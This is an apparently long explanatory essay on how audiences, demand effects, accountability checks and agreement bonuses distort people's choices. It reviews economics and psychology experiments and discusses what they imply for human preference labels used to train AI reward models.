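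In the $1 group, the share of dictators who split the money equally fell from 69% when chance played no part to 34% when chance decided 75% of the time. The share who gave $1 rose from 3% to 48%. At 75%, an onlooker who saw a partner receive $1 should have thought there was only about a one in four chance that the dictator had chosen it.

Some dictators even seem to have paid a dollar for this cover. The share who gave nothing fell from 17% to 10%, presumably because chance never gave the partner nothing in this group, so a dictator who gave nothing would have exposed herself. By giving $1, she could keep $19 without anyone knowing she had chosen to. In the other group, where chance could give the partner nothing, dictators hid their choice by giving nothing instead, and nobody gave $1.

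Dictators may have taken the amount chance might give as a hint about what was acceptable. However, those who later said it was important not to get caught were more likely to choose that amount only when the audience could blame chance. This is some of the clearest evidence that an image term affects choices, because the experiment changed the audience's inferences without changing the money at stake. The result also contradicts the assumption that the observation condition makes no difference.

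The setting was unusually favourable to the effect because the players had just met face to face and everyone in the room would see the result. Most annotators never meet the people who read their labels. In an experiment by Bohnet and Frey with students from the same course, no dictator kept everything when the dictator and recipient could identify each other.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, offered dictators a way to avoid the audience. After deciding how to divide $10 with another person, dictators heard that they could instead leave the game and take $9. The other person would then get nothing, but would never learn that there had been a game. About a third of the dictators left.

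Leaving with $9 is hard to explain as a preference about how much money either person gets. A selfish dictator could have stayed in the game and kept all $10, and one who was content with $9 could have stayed and given the other person a dollar. Leaving makes sense if the dictator would rather pay a dollar than feel uncomfortable keeping the money while the other person knew about it.

An algorithm trained only on the original divisions might infer that these people like to share, but some of them evidently preferred to share only if they had to play. The same could be true of a worker who follows a safety routine on camera but asks for a different shift on filming days.

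### Does the experimenter count as an audience?

If people are generous in experiments because the researcher is watching, they should give less when she can't tell who gave what. In a double-blind dictator game, neither the recipient nor the experimenter can link a decision to a person. Andreoni and Bernheim report that people gave less, and fewer split the money equally, in double-blind experiments by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith.

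Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder came to a different conclusion in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* (2012). They found that anonymity from the experimenter made no significant difference to behaviour in three games: a dictator game; an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing; and a trust game, in which one player sends money hoping the other will return some of it.

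Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, also removed the recipient as an audience. They compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which recipients didn't know where the money came from or that they were part of an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim summarise the result as showing that what the recipient might conclude has only a small effect when she is distant enough from the dictator. People who still give in a double-blind game seem to have reasons that don't depend on what the recipient thinks of them.

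These results don't contradict the experiment with chance, in which the audience was a roomful of fellow students. They suggest that an anonymous researcher is a weak audience, at least for people who expect never to see her again. The failed replication of the watching-eyes experiment showed that real spectators are not always a strong audience either.

So annotators probably don't choose differently just because someone could look at their labels. A reviewer who knows the annotator's name and decides whether she gets more work is much more like the students in the room, while a researcher who downloads the labels years later, with the names removed, is more like the experimenter behind a double-blind procedure.

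### Audiences that want opposite things

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, everyone wants to look generous, but in practice a trait that impresses one audience may embarrass a person in front of another.

In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?* (2015), Bursztyn and Jensen showed that students' choices can depend on whether their classmates will find out. They offered high-school students in Los Angeles free access to an online preparation course for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each student randomly received one of two sign-up forms, which were identical except that one promised to keep the decision private from classmates and the other said classmates would find out.

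In ordinary classes, sign-up was 11 percentage points lower when classmates would find out. In honours classes, which are more advanced, this made no difference overall. The most informative results came from students who took both kinds of class. Making the decision public made them less likely to sign up if they got the offer in an ordinary class, but more likely if they got it in an honours class.

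The researchers didn't assign students to these classes, but they randomised privacy within each one. A student's ambitions are unlikely to change much between lessons, so the best explanation for the difference is the change of audience. In the model's terms, the weight on looking studious was negative in one class and positive in the other.

Shifting every label in the same direction therefore can't correct a dataset for image management. Suppose an annotator in a politically mixed team compares two replies about gun control. She might favour the stricter one if she expects a liberal reviewer and the more permissive one if she expects a conservative. If each reviewer gets half the labels, the errors may cancel out in the average, but most of the individual labels are still affected. If one reviewer gets all the labels, the errors don't cancel out.

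### Sensitive questions and public lies

When an honest answer would be embarrassing, survey respondents tend to give one that makes a better impression, a tendency researchers call social desirability bias. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan reviewed the evidence on topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. They concluded that misreporting is quite common and depends largely on the situation. It matters whether the person has something embarrassing to report and how the survey asks about it.

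They also concluded that this misreporting is mostly deliberate. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with a third party, so they tend to admit more on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. Techniques such as randomised response and list experiments hide an individual's answer even from the researcher.

Comparing two chatbot replies is usually less sensitive than reporting drug use. For most labels about recipes or spreadsheets, the image term is probably negligible. The survey evidence is more relevant when a choice would reveal something about the annotator, such as when she judges sexual content, ethnic jokes or advice on how to avoid tax.

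In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when many people misrepresent themselves at once. He defines preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. This is narrower than image management, because a woman who gives to charity in front of her neighbours may not be misrepresenting anything. An annotator falsifies her preference when she feels pressure to say the cleaner of two jokes is better and says so, though she thinks the opposite.

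One person's falsification affects what others believe. If everyone in an office praises a new policy that most of them dislike, each critic may think she is the only one and keep quiet. Public support then appears solid, but it may collapse when a few people speak up and the others learn that they agree. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

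Something similar could happen on a smaller scale if annotators see one another's answers before giving their own. Their agreement would then partly reflect what each thought was safe to say. Asking more annotators under the same conditions would only strengthen the false consensus.

### When likes on X became private

Until June 2024, anyone on the social network X could see which posts another user had liked. On 12 June, X hid this information from everyone except the user and the post's author. If fear for their reputation had been stopping people from liking controversial posts, those posts should have received more likes after the change.

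Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When "Likers" Go Private*, looked for such a rise in 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They classed 807 accounts as risky to be seen endorsing. These belonged to politicians, political influencers, people on a list of extremists, and sex workers on OnlyFans. The other 261 belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

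The researchers compared the change in likes for the risky accounts with the change for the others, so that a general rise or fall in activity on X would not affect the result. Likes for the risky accounts rose 1.0% relative to the rest (95% confidence interval −2.3% to +4.3%). Likes on the risky accounts' posts fell 1.0% relative to reposts, which had stayed public (interval −2.5% to +0.5%).

Likes increased more for some types of account, rising by 6.3% for the listed extremists and 12.5% for left-leaning influencers compared with the less risky accounts. But neither rise was statistically significant in the comparison with reposts, so something else had probably made these accounts more popular.

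This is good evidence against a large effect on the total. If a controversial post would otherwise have received 1,000 likes, the first comparison is compatible with anything from 977 to 1,043. It is not compatible with hundreds of extra likes from people who had held back until likes were private. Chuai and colleagues go further and describe the weekly effects as truly null, treating any change of less than 1% as too small to matter. The overall interval is too wide to support that, since it includes a rise of more than 4%.

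The result is also weak evidence about individual people. Some may not have known about the change. When the researchers later surveyed 203 American users, about 46% said they had first heard of it from the survey. Those who did know may have remembered that a post's author could still see who liked it. Others may already have had a second account for anything embarrassing. A small number of very active users and automated accounts also produce a large share of all likes, and automated accounts have no reputation to protect.

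The behavior of the students in Los Angeles suggests another possibility. A public like can bring approval from people on the same side as well as disapproval from everyone else. When likes became private, some users may have started liking posts they had been ashamed to endorse, while others stopped because their friends would no longer notice. If these changes offset each other, the total number of likes would stay the same even though users' behavior had changed.

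In the survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if likes were public and if likes were private. For all six controversial topics, including abortion, immigration and gun control, the average rating was 3.3 to 5.1 points higher when likes were private. The difference was significant for pop culture (3.7 points) but not for art or for charities that fight hunger.

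Chuai and colleagues mistakenly write that these individual increases were too small to change the average for the group. The average of the individual changes equals the change in the group's average. For abortion, the group's average rose from 35.5 to 40.3, the same 4.8 points that individuals reported. The confidence intervals for the two averages overlap because people differ greatly in how often they like anything, so it is better to compare each person with herself, which shows a small but reliable increase.

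However, people who say they would like a post may not actually do so. The participants also rated each topic under both conditions, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected. Together, the two parts of the study suggest that making likes private has at most a modest effect on behavior on X. They do not show how much larger the effect might be for someone who cannot use a second account, knows exactly who is looking, and depends on that person for her income.

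### The audience in one's own head

People also care what they think of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that their formula still works if the audience is the person's future self. A person remembers what she did more easily than why she did it, so she may later judge her character by her actions. In this version, x is the chance that she will forget her real motives, and the image term is the value of thinking well of herself.

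*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) gave people ways to avoid a clear link between their choices and the consequences for someone else. In one version of its dictator game, the dictator didn't know how her choice would affect the other player but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many people didn't click, and fair choices became less common. Neither concern for the other player alone nor interest in money alone explains why they would avoid free information. People also avoid it when the experimenter cannot link decisions to individuals, so they probably aren't doing it only to look good to the experimenter. Not knowing allows them to take the money and still think of themselves as fair.

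Self-image may also affect what people report in anonymous surveys. Bénabou and Tirole cite an anonymous survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who asked about 1,300 people what mattered to them in a car. Most put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom, but thought their neighbours had nearly the opposite priorities. They can't all have been right, so they may have been flattering themselves or being unfair to their neighbours. Car dealers gave answers somewhere in between.

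A private preference, by definition, excludes the influence of other people, but it can still reflect how the chooser likes to see herself. If a woman washes up when she is alone because she likes to think of herself as tidy, that is part of her private preference, whereas washing up to impress her mother-in-law is not. Similarly, a user alone with a chatbot may choose a long, scholarly reply over a short one because she likes to think of herself as someone who reads such things. Promising her anonymity would not change her choice, and even a dataset collected in complete privacy would record it as a preference for long replies.

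## Giving the data collector what seems to be wanted

A demand effect is a change in behaviour caused by a person's guess at what the researcher or data collector wants. Suppose an annotator compares replies from two unnamed chatbots and recognises one as the client's new model. She assumes the client hopes it will win, so she picks it whenever the replies are close. She is trying to help, and doesn't expect anyone to think better of her for it. She may even know that the company deletes her name from the labels.

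A demand effect occurs when people act on what they think an audience hopes to find. This motive can conflict with image management, in which people try to influence what the audience will conclude about them. If participants believe a researcher wants to show how selfish people are, some may act more selfishly than usual, even though it makes them look worse. Anonymity weakens the motive to manage one's image, but anonymous participants can still try to help the researcher.

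### Wanting the study to succeed

The psychiatrist Martin Orne drew attention to the problem in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). The paper opens with a 1908 remark about subjects' "cheerful willingness" to report whatever the investigator is most eager to find. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that suggest a study's hypothesis to participants, including the wording of the instructions and any rumours they have heard.

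Orne once tried to find a task so dull that people would refuse to continue. He gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), Orne described the subject as an active participant whose view of the whole situation may profoundly affect her behaviour.

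A demand effect occurs only if a person forms some idea, right or wrong, of what the collector wants and cares enough to act on it. An annotator who wrongly believes that a company likes long replies will still distort its data if she chooses them to please the company.

### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers can't rely on asking participants whether they were trying to please, because the answer might be another attempt to please. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead deliberately strengthened the effect of this wish to please by telling one group that they expected high answers and another that they expected low ones. If these cues are stronger than any hints already in the study, the average answer of people with no wish to please should lie between the two groups' averages.

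In slightly simplified notation, their model has each person choose the action a that maximises

v(a) + φ·E(h)·a

Here v(a) is what she gets from the action itself, and φ is how much she wants to please the researcher. E(h) is her belief about what he wants, from −1 if she is sure he wants a low action to +1 if she is sure he wants a high one. The second term is zero if she doesn't care about pleasing the researcher or has no idea what he wants. In either case, she makes what de Quidt and colleagues call her natural choice. That choice can still reflect a wish to look good to the other players, so it isn't quite a private preference.

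Suppose the wording of a dictator game hints that the researcher hopes for generosity, and a participant's belief is 0.3. The researcher then tells her that he expects people to give little, which she treats as a signal of strength 0.5 in the opposite direction. Under the model's updating rule, her belief becomes (0.3 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or about −0.24. She now gives less than she naturally would, so her gift is a valid lower bound on her natural giving.

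If the signal's strength were only 0.2, her belief would be (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.11. She would still give more than she naturally would, so the supposed lower bound would be too high. The cue therefore has to be at least as informative as the hints it opposes. Researchers cannot check this directly because they do not observe the natural choice.

The method also assumes that people generally follow the cues rather than defy them. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having 999 people play a game once without a cue and again after a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way. Comparing demand effects across tasks requires the further assumption that people respond more to the cues in tasks where the original hints affected them more.

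### Expectations and favours

The main study consisted of seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, roughly 16,000 of them on Mechanical Turk and the rest from a panel that resembled the US population. In the weak cue, participants read that the researchers expected people who were shown these instructions to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong cue, they read that they would do the researchers a favour by giving, investing or working more (or less) than they normally would. The table shows the gap between the "more" and "less" groups, in standard deviations, for people on Mechanical Turk who played for real stakes.

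| Task | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Returning money in a trust game | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Setting the lowest offer to accept in an ultimatum game | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Dividing money in a dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Investing at unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Making an offer in an ultimatum game | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Investing at known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
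| Sending money in a trust game | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Reporting coin flips, with pay for each head | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Choosing between money now and in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Pressing keys without a bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |

The average gap was 0.13 standard deviations with weak cues and about 0.6 with strong ones. In the dictator game, people dividing a dollar gave 32 or 38 cents depending on which weak cue they received, and 25 or 43 cents depending on which strong cue they received. With weak cues, only the three largest gaps were clearly different from zero. All three came from decisions about how to treat another player, where many people may be unsure what is appropriate.

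Some people probably even misreported facts to help the researchers. In the coin task, participants flipped a coin ten times and earned 10 cents for each head they reported. Honest reports would average about 5 heads, but participants reported an average of 6.1 when the researchers asked for more and 5.1 when the researchers asked for fewer.

Pay made people less responsive to strong cues in the key-pressing task. Without a bonus, they scored about 1,620 points in ten minutes when the researchers asked them to work harder and 1,020 when asked to ease off. With a bonus of one cent per hundred points, the gap fell to about 170 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to participants as a 20% increase in this bonus. In the games, however, it made little difference whether the money was real or hypothetical.

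People in the representative panel responded just as much as Mechanical Turk workers, who might seem especially keen to please because they need good approval ratings to get work. This is mildly reassuring about using paid online workers, but the workers' approval ratings probably didn't depend on which way they answered, whereas an annotator's might.

The size of the problem depends on which cue is more realistic. In a 2017 draft, de Quidt and colleagues emphasised the strong cues and saw "significant potential for bias". In the published version, they emphasised the weak cues and concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. If the same gaps applied to preference labels, and annotators were otherwise evenly split between two replies, the weak-cue gap of 0.13 standard deviations would move the share choosing a given reply from 47% to 53%, and the strong-cue gap of 0.6 would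 move it from 35% to 65%. A data company that rejects work it dislikes gives a stronger cue than a researcher who asks for a favour.

Even in laboratories, the weak cues may sometimes be too weak. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five earlier dictator-game studies. Four varied anonymity, and the fifth varied whether a white foreigner was present in a session in Sierra Leone. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, slightly more than the 17% gap between the weak cues. In two of the anonymity studies, by Hoffman and colleagues, the reduction was close to or somewhat larger than the 42% gap between the strong cues.

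George Loewenstein suggested that the unusual precautions to hide choices in Hoffman's experiment may have led participants to infer that the researchers expected selfishness. If so, part of the fall in giving under double-blind conditions was a demand effect, not a result of participants being less concerned about their image.

Demand effects should matter most when an annotator values the two replies about equally. Suppose her wish to please adds 0.5 to the value of the reply she thinks the client wants. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this raises her chance of choosing it from 50% to 62% if she is otherwise indifferent, but only from 95% to 97% if she already strongly prefers it.

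### Surveys with an obvious purpose

Mummolo and Peterson studied demand effects in political survey experiments. In an early version of their work, described by de Quidt and colleagues, they told some participants that they expected job candidates with names suggesting they were white to get more interviews, and told others that they expected the reverse. This changed participants' answers only modestly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear weapons that uses similar survey methods, reports that the published 2019 study likewise found that telling people about the researchers' goals and hypotheses had little impact on the estimated treatment effects.

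People may also understand what a study is about without trying to confirm its hypothesis. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, in which 73% of respondents said one of its aims was to understand how creators affect political attitudes. But the researchers doubt that demand explains their results. They used official records to identify the 28% of participants who said they had voted but had not. These people were evidently willing to give a flattering answer, yet the estimated effects were nearly the same for them as for participants who reported accurately. This is better evidence against image management than against demand, because someone who lies about voting may not want to confirm a hypothesis.

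An annotator sees many similar pairs, which gives her more chances to work out what the collector wants. A survey that asks each person both versions of a question carries a similar risk. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston got substantively similar results from such surveys and from ones that put each version to different people.

These findings are less reassuring for AI developers than for political scientists. A survey experiment usually measures the difference between two groups, so a hint that raises everyone's answers by the same amount cancels out. Developers train on the answers themselves, so if every annotator slightly favors polite replies because she thinks the company likes them, that bias stays in the reward model.

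The cancellation can also fail in experiments. In one of de Quidt and colleagues' examples, a participant would naturally give $4 in each of two dictator games. She thinks the researcher wants generosity in one and selfishness in the other, so she gives $5 in the first and nothing in the second. The researcher would find a $5 effect that doesn't reflect her preferences.

### Teaching annotators how to choose

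In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to influence annotators so that their labels would match what the learning algorithm assumes. The researchers used a simple game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. They first taught the annotators how many points each event was worth, then had them compare short routes.

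Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, each move costs 1 point, and arriving earns 50. On one route, it goes three moves the wrong way and collects two coins worth 1 point each. On the other, it goes three moves towards the destination. After three moves, the first route has the better score, −1 compared with −3. But it leaves the van nine moves from the destination, so its best possible final score is 40, compared with 44 for the direct route.

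The usual algorithm assumes that annotators compare the routes' scores so far, called partial return. An alternative assumes that they compare regret, which is how far each route falls short of the best possible play. In this example, an annotator who minimises regret prefers the direct route. The researchers tried to move annotators towards each rule by displaying the relevant numbers beside each route, training people to calculate and use them, or changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making.

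| Intervention | People per group | Moved labels towards score so far? | Moved labels towards lower regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then labelling a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

Showing the numbers worked even though the researchers didn't tell anyone to use them. However, it isn't practical for real labelling, because a developer who already knew the correct score for every output wouldn't need labels. Rewording the question is much easier but had weaker effects. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, neither new question clearly had its intended effect, and one moved labels towards a rule the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

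The statistical tests in the smaller experiments treat several hundred labels as independent observations, although only nine or ten people in each group produced them. If one person misunderstood the task, that would affect many labels, so the reported significance levels make the results look more certain than they are.

The researchers also removed people who failed a comprehension test or chose a route that ended in the worst possible outcome over one that didn't. This excluded 33 of 60 people from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment. The training experiment lost 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group that learned to use the score so far, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people remain in each, so part of the difference between the groups might come from who was left.

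Labels that fit the algorithm's assumption better did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to use the score so far (the partial return) made their labels much more predictable under that rule, but the algorithm learned comparatively poor reward functions from those labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness in recovering rewards from partial return.

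### Whether only the expression changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their approach changes how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. If this is right, a developer could ask annotators to use a convenient rule and still learn what the annotators want.

The experiments don't fully test this. The researchers told everyone what coins, moves and arrivals were worth, then judged the labels against those values. They never separately measured what the participants cared about after the training. Labeling in the game was therefore closer to applying a given set of values than to choosing the reply one likes.

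An analyst also cannot tell from a single label whether an annotator's rule or her values changed. If the training leads her to choose the wrong turn with the two coins, she may have switched to comparing the scores so far. Or she may still compare the best final scores but now think a coin is worth 4 points instead of 1, so that the wrong turn would lead to a final score of 46, which beats 44. A large set of varied pairs could help separate these explanations, but only if the analyst has a good idea of which rules people might be using.

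Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do address a related objection, that the interventions merely taught people the point values better. In that case, the best-taught group's labels should have fitted both rules better than the other groups' labels did. Instead, each group's labels usually fitted best under the rule the researchers had promoted to it. This is good evidence that people didn't just understand the game better, but it doesn't rule out a change in what they valued.

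A survey after the training experiment supports their claim more directly. People taught to choose the higher score so far rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while people taught the regret rule gave theirs an average of 6.3. The first rule still had a strong effect on labels. Some annotators evidently followed it without being convinced it picked the better route, which fits a change in how they expressed their preferences better than a change in their values.

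But the same result is a warning to anyone who wants to learn private preferences. The researchers had given the annotators practice questions, told them which answers were correct, and then asked which path had the "highest score so far". The labels answered that question well, but they were not necessarily good evidence of which route the annotators would have chosen if left alone.

The results may also apply only loosely to chatbots. In most current training, an annotator judges a single reply, so there is no sequence of moves in which the score so far could differ from the best final score. More broadly, the study shows that people will learn and apply a rule they only partly agree with, and most annotation guidelines consist of such rules.

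### Answering to a checker

Accountability is a person's expectation that she may have to justify her judgements to someone. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that the effect of accountability depends heavily on whether people know what the audience thinks. If they know, they tend to adopt a position the audience will accept. They are more likely to think carefully and consider possible objections if they don't know the audience's views and learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves.

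People who must justify a decision are most likely to think carefully when their audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. If they learn that they must justify the decision only after committing to it, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. Telling an annotator about a review after she has submitted her labels may therefore make her more stubborn without making her more accurate.

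A new annotator may not know her reviewer's views at first, but after he rejects twenty of her labels for favoring short answers, she will know that he prefers longer ones. His reviews may then encourage her to conform instead of thinking carefully.

Companies have good reasons to check annotators' work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that more than 20% of labels are noisy in many datasets, and note that tired annotators may answer at random to save effort. Common safeguards include expert review, test questions with known answers, and measures of agreement between annotators. But preferences often have no correct answer, so an expert may mistake an honest difference of opinion for carelessness.

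Liu and colleagues propose checking whether an annotator labels a pair the same way when she sees it again. In their basic model, she either considers the pair carefully and gives her genuine preference or labels it at random, and self-consistency can help distinguish these cases. The model doesn't include an annotator who reads carefully and then reports what she thinks the company wants. She could be perfectly consistent and so look like an ideal worker.

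They also compare an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a threshold of measured quality with pay that rises steadily with the score. With n checked labels, the company's loss from not observing quality directly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus, and to 1/n under steadily rising pay. A company that checks many labels therefore does better with steadily rising pay. This result assumes that a higher score means more careful work. If annotators can also raise their scores by guessing what the checker wants, better incentives will improve their guesses too.

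Developers must also decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, a choice that Coyne lists among the basic design decisions in RLHF. Removing them can distort a dataset even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer polite replies and 30 prefer blunt ones. If the company's test questions favour politeness and it dismisses half of the annotators who prefer bluntness, the share who prefer politeness rises from 70% to 82%. The remaining annotators may then learn from the dismissals and start to change their answers.

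### Paid to agree

Suppose an annotator compares two replies to a user who has asked for feedback on a short story. She prefers the blunt reply but expects 70% of other annotators to choose the polite one. The company pays her 10 cents if her label matches that of another annotator picked at random. She can expect to earn 3 cents by reporting her own view and 7 cents by choosing the polite reply, so she will answer honestly only if honesty is worth more than 4 cents to her.

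In general, the temptation to report the expected majority answer is

b·(2q − 1)

where b is the bonus and q is the share of annotators she expects to choose that answer. There is no temptation when she expects an even split, and it rises to 8 cents when she expects 90% to agree. It is also greater if the company compares her label with a majority vote. With three other annotators, the chance that most of them choose the polite reply is about 78%, so the temptation rises from 4 cents to 5.7.

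Suppose 100 annotators face the same bonus. Seventy prefer the polite reply, and 20 of the other 30 label it as better for the money, moving the vote from 70–30 to 90–10. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the estimated difference in reward rises from ln(70/30), or about 0.85, to ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The reward model would correctly learn that most people prefer the polite reply but would greatly overestimate how much better it is.

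A company that measured quality by agreement would see an improvement. The chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree rises from 58% to 82%, even though 20 people have stopped reporting their own view.

Annotators can also misjudge what the majority prefers. If 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the blunt reply but everyone expects the others to choose the polite one, the bonus for matching the majority could produce a unanimous vote for the polite reply. Similarly, office workers may praise a policy because each thinks that she alone dislikes it.

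There seems to be little public evidence on how often paid annotators give the answer they expect from the majority instead of their own. Doing so requires a fairly good idea of how others will answer, and on many pairs the two answers are the same. If one reply says that Paris is in Italy, an annotator can choose the other and match both her own view and the expected majority view. The risk is greater for questions of taste, manners and politics, where she may know that her opinion is unusual.

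### Following the guidelines

An annotator who follows instructions is also giving the collector what he wants, but that doesn't always make her labels wrong. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer replies that send people with chest pain to a doctor, and an annotator marks these replies as better even though she finds them tedious. Her label is accurate for a developer who wants to learn which replies fit the guidelines, but would mislead one who wants to learn which replies people enjoy.

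D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, which have nearly opposite standards for the person doing the work. A survey respondent spoils the data if she gives the interviewer's opinion instead of her own, while a moderator does her job badly if she removes posts according to her own taste instead of the policy. An annotator may be doing either kind of work, depending on the role the developer has in mind.

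Much of the trouble comes from treating moderation as a survey. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF falls short of established survey standards, including those for defining the population and checking that a question measures what it is meant to. Developers often filter out disagreement or collapse it into a single answer, which can make the result look like a broad human preference when it mostly reflects instructions. D'Alonzo and colleagues also found that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate these choices properly.

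De Quidt and colleagues make a related point about experiments on pay. In a real job, workers may respond to a bonus partly because it shows them what their employer wants. A researcher measuring the total effect of bonuses should include this response, but one measuring only how much people value the money should exclude it as a distortion.

The hardest cases are those the guidelines don't settle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators have substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and that their judgements often differ. An annotator who must choose the "more helpful" reply has to decide what "helpful" means. She may use her own judgement, imagine what the user needs, or try to predict which reply her reviewer would mark as correct.

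One way to tell these apart is to ask whether she would give the same label if she took the guidelines just as seriously but knew nobody would check her work. The annotator with the chest-pain replies would, because the instruction is clear. But suppose she also notices that the company's own answers usually favour longer replies, and chooses the longer one to protect her score. The guidelines don't mention length, and without a check she would have picked the shorter reply as more helpful. Her label then records neither her preference nor her honest reading of the guidelines.

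## Knowing that a machine will learn from the choice

A person who knows that a machine will learn from her choice has a reason to choose differently, even if no human ever looks at the record. She may want to make it easier for the machine to work out what she is trying to do. Or she may want the machine to behave in a certain way later, even if she would not behave that way herself.

Suppose the driver who usually goes 35 miles per hour where the limit is 30 is collecting data for a self-driving car. She brakes unusually early at a crossing so that the car's software will connect the stop with the pedestrian. This informs the software about her usual behavior, since she always stops for pedestrians. She also keeps to 30, which is an attempt to shape how the software drives, because she thinks driverless cars should obey the law. If the software could read her mind, she wouldn't need to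 brake early to show why she was stopping. But it would also detect that she likes to drive at 35, so keeping to 30 would no longer hide this.

If a driver brakes early because she knows a car will learn from her, her braking may be better evidence of what she wants than her ordinary driving, provided the algorithm interprets it correctly. Her speed is also evidence of how she wants the car to drive, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how she normally drives.

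### How showing a task differs from doing it

A teaching demonstration is behaviour that someone chooses in order to inform a learner, not only to get the task done. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook just making dinner works as efficiently as she can without contaminating other food. If she is teaching a beginner, she may make sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so he realises it matters.

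Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The observer considers several possible reward functions and uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely each one was to produce the path he saw. He then applies Bayes' rule:

P_observe(R | path) = P_do(path | R)·P(R) / Σ P_do(path | R′)·P(R′)

Here P(R) is how probable he thought the reward function R was beforehand, and the sum covers all the reward functions he considers. The demonstrator knows the true reward function and anticipates this reasoning. She favours paths that would lead him to the right answer:

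P_show(path | R) ∝ P_observe(R | path)^α

The parameter α sets how strongly she favours informative paths. When α is zero, she picks a path at random, and as α grows, she gets closer to always picking the most informative one.

Suppose a woman has to cross a grid to reach a goal in the upper right corner. The observer knows only that the goal is in the upper or lower right corner, and thinks both equally likely. Two equally short routes lead to the upper corner, one that starts by going up and one that starts by going right. If she were just doing the task, she would take each half the time. Someone heading for the lower corner would start by going right, say, 90% of the time.

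If she goes up first, the observer should put the probability that she is heading for the upper corner at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If she goes right first, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. When she is showing, she therefore goes up first 70% of the time with α = 1 and about 84% of the time with α = 2, instead of 50%.

### Two experiments with coloured squares

Ho and colleagues tested the model with 60 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded one because of missing data. Participants moved across a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it. Others had their paths shown to a partner who did not know where the reward was, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did.

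For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would favour a particular route. The people who were showing took that route an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 times for those who were just doing the task. Ho and colleagues count these out of three trials per goal, but their list of trials has only two for one of these goals. Both groups had the same trials, so this does not affect the comparison.

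For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing took a route with several changes of direction more often. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. If so, people use some signals that the model does not include, and an algorithm based on the model could misinterpret those signals.

The second experiment had another 60 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 58 of them. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, with a loss of 2 points. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. Participants who were showing knew that someone would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

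People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it wandered over several colours of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. These detours make sense because someone who reaches the goal over white tiles reveals little about whether orange is safe.

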